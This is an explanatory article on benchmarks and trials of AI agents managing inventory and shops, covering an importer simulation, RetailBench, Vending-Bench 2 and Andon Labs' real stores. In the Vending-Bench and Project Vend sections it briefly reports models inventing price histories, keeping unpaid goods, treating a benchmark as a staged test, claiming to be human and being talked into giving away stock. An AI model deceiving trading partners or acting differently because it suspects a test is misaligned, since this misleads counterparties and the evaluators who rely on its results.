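In the simulation, a week of tension leads to a real canal closure with probability 50% and to a false alarm with probability 20%. Both begin with the same collapse in ship traffic, so when traffic collapses, the oracle puts the probability of a real closure at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. It can tell which one it was a week later, when traffic either recovers or stays down.

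The agent's score is

(cost of the rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the rule − cost of the oracle)

where the rule is a base-stock rule with a fixed target, which ignores all the warning signs. An agent that does no better than the rule scores 0, and one that matches the oracle's average cost scores 1. In one sequence the rule cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

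The comparison is fair in that the agent and the oracle get the same data. But the oracle also has the simulation's true probabilities, such as the 50% and 20% above, while the agent gets only a description in words.

### Beliefs and costs, scored separately

The agent must write a short explanation with every order. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, reads each explanation without seeing the true state and lists the problems the agent identifies as active. Deb and Krishnan count a problem as noticed if the agent names it after it begins. They also calculate how often the importer runs short in weeks when the agent has correctly named a problem.

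They ran each model once on each of the 50 sequences, finishing in July 2026.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems noticed | 88% | 88% | 84% | 87% |
| Average delay in noticing, weeks | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average score | 0.49 | 0.62 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| Average score, port congestion with rising demand | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.68 | −0.24 |
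| Sequences in which it cost less than the rule | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Shortages in correctly diagnosed weeks | 34% | 26% | 26% | 24% |

The two models with negative scores detected problems slightly sooner than the other two. Some very bad results pulled down DeepSeek's average, but its median score was 0.15 and it beat the rule in more than half of the sequences. Grok's median was −0.08.

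The last row is not a ranking of the models. Grok had the fewest shortages in diagnosed weeks but cost more than the rule in most sequences, apparently because it spent too much on protection. Serious problems are also easier to notice, so shortages were more common in the problem weeks that the models diagnosed. Claude ran short in 34% of those weeks and in only 19% of the ones it missed, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Some shortages resulted from orders placed weeks earlier, before the problem began.

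### Empty shelves behind a blocked port

In the sequence where Claude scored 0.26, a correct diagnosis led it to place a bad order. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and a seasonal rise in demand began in week 20.

In week 16, Claude noticed that ships were waiting ten days for a berth. It skipped that week's sea order and planned to look again when the congestion eased. The congestion got worse and delayed the sea orders Claude placed later.

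By week 22, the importer had been out of stock for two weeks. Claude noted that 104 units were in transit, described them as four to five weeks of supply, and ordered nothing. Weeks 21 to 24 all ended with no stock and cost between $660 and $823 each. When the port congestion cleared in week 25, the delayed goods arrived together. The oracle had kept placing modest orders, timed to arrive after the congestion.

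The figure of four to five weeks is roughly right at the normal 20 units a week, but at the seasonal average of 30, 104 units last about three and a half weeks. More importantly, customers could not buy any of them yet. An order placed in week 22 would have taken about three weeks by sea and arrived just as the port reopened.

Claude still spent 6% less than the base-stock rule in this sequence, and it usually did much better when congestion and rising demand coincided. DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in goods and ordered 80 more units by sea when 117 were already in transit. Those 197 units equaled almost ten weeks of normal demand. The importer still had to pay for these measures after the canal reopened, and DeepSeek scored −1.45.

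### What a correct diagnosis leaves out

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mostly at acting rather than at understanding the situation. The detection rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because understanding a problem requires judging how long it will last as well as naming it.

When the simulated port is congested, it has an 85% chance of staying congested the following week, for up to about eight weeks. The oracle has access to this probability, but the agent's instructions don't include it. Claude's decision to wait for better conditions may therefore reflect a poor forecast of the delay as much as a failure to act on the information it had. Likewise, DeepSeek had no information in the first week showing that the canal closure would be short.

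The detection rates also leave out false alarms. An agent that named all six problems every week would detect each one immediately without knowing which were real. False alarms can be expensive, as they were in InventoryBench. The published rates combine all six kinds of problem, so they don't show how well the models responded to changes in demand alone.

Deb and Krishnan's evidence on spending is stronger. In each of the nine sequences where Claude did worse than the rule, it spent more on air freight than the entire difference between their results. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so Claude was usually responding to real problems but overpaid to deal with them.

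GPT-5.4 rarely used the available remedies. In 87% of the sequences that contained a price spike, it never locked in freight rates, although locking was free. In 63% of the sequences with serious quality problems, it never inspected a delivery. Deb and Krishnan treat both as failures to act, but skipping an inspection was often reasonable. When quality is at its worst, about 6% of units are defective, or 1.2 in a delivery of 20, and inspection recovers about 70% of those. Even if each recovered unit avoids $15 of rework and a $20 lost sale, inspection saves about $29, less than its $40 fee. At that defect rate, inspection saves more than the fee only for deliveries of more than about 27 units.

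### A supermarket that runs out of money

A shop is much more complex than an importer with one product. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with up to 96 products, using sales records from the Dominick's chain. The agent chooses suppliers, places orders, sets prices and pays a fixed daily rent. Deliveries take up to a week, and unsold goods eventually expire. The simulation ends if the shop misses its rent for five days in a row.

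Each product has a level of appeal, U, which depends on its price, customer reviews and the news. The probability that a customer buys product j is

p_j = e^(U_j) / (1 + Σ e^(U_i))

where the sum covers all the products, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Suppose 1,000 customers visit a shop with two products, each with an appeal of −3. It sells about 45 of each. If a news story raises one product's appeal by 0.4, that product sells about 66 and the other about 44. The agent therefore has to notice changes in demand for individual products, and raising sales of one can reduce sales of another. The full model also includes extra effects between similar products.

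Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in three versions of the shop. The easiest has five product categories and no news. The middle version has 20 categories, and the hardest adds changing supplier prices and 20 news items a day, about 90% of which have no effect.

In the paper's own method, the agent reviews the shop and sets a strategy once a day, then carries it out without changing it. This table compares three models in the easiest shop, using that method and another in which the agent reflects at the end of each day. It also includes a hand-written policy that can read the simulation's internal data.

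| | Days in business, fixed daily strategy | Days in business, reflection each evening |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 52 | 55 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 54 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 64 |
| Hand-written policy | 180 | 180 |

The easiest shop starts with $10,000 and pays $250 a day in rent. A manager who bought and sold nothing could pay the rent for 40 days and would fail on about day 45. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 lasted only 7 to 13 days longer than this idle manager would. The fixed strategy helped only GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's average and maximum are identical, which suggests the figure comes from a single run.

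These shops failed even without news, so their failure doesn't show that the agents adapt poorly to shocks. The shops did not do much worse in the hardest version than in the middle one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because news takes time to affect the business, so a shop that fails early avoids much of the effect. According to Deb and Krishnan, only a few models keep a shop running for RetailBench's full 180 days.

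### Unstable plans and impossible orders

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to unstable plans. The agents' broad aims changed little, but even in the easiest shop, the lists of products and suppliers they intended to act on varied much more. To measure the similarity of two days' lists, the researchers divided the number of items on both lists by the number of distinct items across the two. Two lists of four products with three in common have a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6.

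They then measured how much this similarity fluctuated over time. This is an imperfect test of stability, because an agent that replaced its whole list every day would have a constant similarity of 0 and appear perfectly stable. Some changes to the list are also sensible, since a product that has just been reordered needs less attention the next day.

Other failures came less from poor adaptation than from not checking relevant information. The agents checked stock on 95% of days and sales on 85%, but the current price on only 44% and recent customer reviews on 13%. Reviews affect demand in this simulation, and an agent that doesn't read them can't respond when they change, however well it reasons. Sales tended to be higher in runs where agents checked reviews more often.

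The agents also struggled with the larger shops. In the middle version, the hand-written policy sold about 35 different products a day, while Gemini 3 Flash sold 14 and the other models in that comparison sold seven or fewer.

The researchers found 197 invalid or absurd price changes and 125 excessive orders. Kimi K2 ordered 18,000 units of one product, almost half the shop's storage capacity, and raised another product's price from $0.25 to $999. Agents also planned around 14 products that did not exist. The 18,000-unit order differs from the runaway orders in the earthquake test, where each large order caused the next. A limit on order size and a check against the product list would stop many of these errors but would not improve the agent's forecasting.

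### A simulated vending machine for a year

The best-known long test of this kind is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the AI company Andon Labs introduced it in 2025. Early agents often lost track of what they were doing. Deb and Krishnan note that Backlund and Petersson ruled out a full context window (the limit on how much text a model can process at once) as the cause.

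The later version, Vending-Bench 2, starts each agent with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a year. It tests changes in supply more directly than changes in demand. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and deliveries may arrive late or not at all, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* and Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Sales vary with the season and the weather, according to a third-party summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. But the final balance doesn't show how well an agent handled those changes.

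The scores below for the two oldest models come from Futurism. The rest come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the leaderboard in its *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
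| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |

The early collapses are no longer typical of the leading models, which now stay in business for the year and multiply their starting money many times over. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance, although this figure does not come from a person playing.

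An earlier model, GPT-5.1, trusted suppliers too much. It paid one that turned out to be out of business, and it bought soda at $2.40 a can. An agent could avoid the first mistake by checking that the supplier was still trading, so the mistake is better evidence of gullibility than of slow adaptation. More recent models are less trusting, but their balances also include gains from dishonesty. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

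Newer models do not always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and the even newer Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. Fable 5.2 identified the task as a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier went out of business, it treated the failure as staged. It also bargained weakly and missed wholesale discounts by placing only small orders. The report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the small orders. But a model that treats a lost supplier as part of a test may respond differently than it would if it took the business to be real, so the result is a doubtful guide to real shops.

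### Real shops run by Claude

Andon Labs and Anthropic also tried real sales in Project Vend, in which a Claude agent called Claudius ran a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it lost money at first, let staff talk it into steep discounts and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. At a later kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, as Futurism reports. Reporters also manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These failures came from poor judgment and gullibility, and would have happened even with steady demand.

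Andon Market, a gift shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026, offers slightly more evidence on demand. Its manager is an agent called Luna, which began with $100,000 and has two human employees. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a bzh.life article citing Bloomberg, reports that Luna at first scheduled too few staff for the busy weekend period and changed the rota only after discussing it with the team. A weekend rush is a small, regular peak that a shop can prepare for. Because people intervened, the episode doesn't show that Luna could have corrected the mistake from sales data alone.

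Other problems look more like poor memory and planning. The Spider's Web article *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on the New York Times, reports that Luna kept ordering candles and that scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale. At the time, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than the models in STOCKTAKE.

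The shop had lost about $13,000 by the April report. In September, Slashdot relayed an SFGate reporter's account that the shop had no customers during a visit and was losing money fast. There is no similar shop with a human manager for comparison, so the losses could be due as much to the location and the $7,500 monthly rent as to Luna's decisions.

Andon Market has not yet operated through a full Christmas season. None of these simulations or trials measures how an agent orders stock or sets prices for a retailer during the holidays, the year's largest peak in demand.
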